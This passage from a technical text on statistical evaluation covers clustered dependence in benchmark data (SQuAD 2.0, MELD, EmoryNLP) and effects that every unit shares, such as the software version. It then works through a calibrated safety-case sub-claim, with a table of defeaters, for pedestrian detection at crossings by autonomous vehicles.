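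Some groups overlap instead of nesting. If each driver works on many days and several drivers are out each day, two trips can share a driver, a day, both or neither. Grouping by driver alone or by day alone then misses some of the dependence. *Cluster-Robust Inference* gives a variance formula for this case, which adds the variance from grouping trips by driver to the variance from grouping them by day, then subtracts the variance from grouping them by driver and day together. The subtraction keeps pairs of trips that share both from being counted twice. The formula measures precision, but it does not make the trips exchangeable.

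### Questions from one article and dialogues from one series

SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, shows how easy it is to miss a level of grouping. Its development set has 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs from 35 articles. Noonan scored each question by how strongly a language model preferred "no answer" to its best answer. Within paragraphs, the threshold-indicator correlation at the 90th percentile, which measures whether scores above that percentile tend to occur together, was 0.064. When Noonan shuffled the paragraph labels, only 5% of the correlations were above 0.0074, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The correlation between the scores themselves was −0.0026, which on its own would have suggested that grouping by paragraph was unnecessary.

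The paragraph may still be too low a level, because paragraphs from the same article share a subject. Noonan therefore does not calculate an effective sample size from these figures. In a rough calculation that assumes equal group sizes, the 11,873 questions carry as much information as about 7,600 independent ones if only questions about the same paragraph are correlated. If questions about different paragraphs of the same article also have a correlation of 0.01, the figure falls to about 2,400. The drop is large because the average article has about 340 questions, so even a tiny correlation affects many pairs. Such a correlation would also be hard to measure with only 35 articles.

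Dialogues from television series have a similar problem. When Wen and colleagues split MELD and EmoryNLP, two collections of such dialogues, so that no episode was in both the training and test sets, their models' scores changed little. This is only weak evidence that episodes don't matter. The models ranked shifts little better than chance on MELD and no better than chance on EmoryNLP, so shared episodes could have inflated their scores only slightly. The comparison also measures how much a model benefits from seeing an episode in training, not how much coverage varies between episodes. Recurring characters were still in both sets. If the main characters appear in nearly every episode, splitting by episode can't separate them, and the results may not apply to other speakers.

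### Causes that every unit shares

Adding more units reduces the effect of differences between units, but not the effect of anything they all share. If every trip used the same software version, an error specific to that version affects all of them.

Suppose miss rates vary between software versions around an average of 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 100 independent trips, the standard error of the current version's miss rate is 2.2 points, and with 10,000 trips it is 0.2. But if the team uses this rate to predict the next version's, the typical error falls only from 3.6 to 2.8 points, because two versions typically differ by 2.8 points. More data from one version can't reduce that difference or show how large it is. Permuting labels or bootstrapping can't detect it either, because the version never varies in the data.

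The solution is to condition the claim on the version. Trips can be exchangeable within a version, and the guarantee then applies only to that version. Salay and colleagues do this in their safety-case template, where every probability refers to one perception component. The template also states the assumption that all other components work as designed.

Other common causes include the camera model, the map and the labelling instructions. If annotators follow instructions to ignore people behind glass doors, no calibration trip will show that the detector misses someone about to step out. For a chatbot, all conversations share the model version and the operator's hidden instructions, so an update can change every conversation on the same day.

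When a condition changes, the team needs new evidence, but not always new recordings. A new camera requires new trips, but the team can run a new detector on the old camera images if it was not trained on them and the change does not alter how the car drives.

### A worked sub-claim

Suppose a team has to show that its cars detect pedestrians accurately enough at crossings. It avoids the problem of shared trips by drawing its 100 scenes from across the fleet's records. In the past year, the fleet made 20,000 trips of half an hour on average, with 60,000 approaches to crossings. The team draws 100 of these approaches at random and labels 50 frames of each. The sub-claim is:

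*For software version 5 in the present fleet and cities, a safety margin equal to the 96th smallest calibration score is large enough throughout at least 90% of next year's approaches to crossings, with at least 95% confidence. At six approaches per hour, there will be at most 0.6 failed approaches per hour on average.*

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such a claim a *defeater*. The table lists possible defeaters for each part.

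| Part | What the team states | How a reviewer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One approach to a crossing. Its score is the largest position error in any of its 50 frames, and an undetected pedestrian counts as an infinite error. | Show that the 50 frames end before the car reaches the crossing. |
| How units were drawn | At random from a list of all 60,000 approaches, which the team compiled from maps and vehicle positions. | Find approaches missing from the list, or unusable recordings that the team replaced with others. |
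| Why future units are exchangeable | Next year will have the same cars, routes and mix of seasons. | Point to planned new routes, or show that coverage changed during the past year. |
| Number of units | 100, nearly all from different trips. | Show that version 5 trained on some of these trips. |
| Guarantee | The margin is large enough for at least 90% of approaches, with at least 95% confidence. | Show that the team calibrated several versions and chose the one with the smallest margin. |
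| Step to the hazard unit | 10% of six approaches per hour is 0.6. | Show that cars will pass more crossings per hour next year. |
| Conditions | Version 5, the present cameras and planner, and the present labelling rules. | Find an update that changed any of them. |

The confidence level comes from the Beta distribution for 100 independent scores, which gives a 2.4% probability that the 96th smallest score covers fewer than 90% of approaches. But if the team calibrates ten versions and picks the one with the smallest margin, the probability that its margin is too small could be as high as 24%.

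Missing recordings can be just as damaging. If uploads tend to fail after hard braking, the lost approaches may be the most dangerous. The cautious solution is to give every missing approach an infinite score. If four approaches are missing and no pedestrians went undetected, the margin is the largest score observed, but a fifth missing approach makes the margin infinite and the claim fails.

The weakest part is probably the assumption of exchangeability with next year, which the random draw can't justify. The team could set a margin using approaches from the first half of the year and test it on the second half, with standard errors grouped by week to allow for shared weather. Good coverage in the second half would support the assumption without proving it, but poor coverage could defeat the claim even if coverage over the whole year looks fine. The guarantee is also an average over the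 year, so it does not ensure 90% coverage in January.

Salay and colleagues follow the principle that only the lowest claims should depend on evidence, and the steps above them should follow mathematically. This helps a reviewer decide where to look. Multiplying 10% by six is one such mathematical step, and it holds even if failures come in runs, because it concerns only the average number of failures. It also weights trips with many crossings correctly, because the team sampled approaches instead of trips. If the requirement limits failed trips instead, the average of three approaches per trip bounds the share of trips with a failed approach at 30%, again without assuming independence.

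These bounds are far too weak to show that the cars are safe, even though most failed approaches would not end in a collision. Even the strictest average error rate that 100 units can support, about 1%, would allow one failed approach every 17 hours, so a stronger claim would require more approaches.
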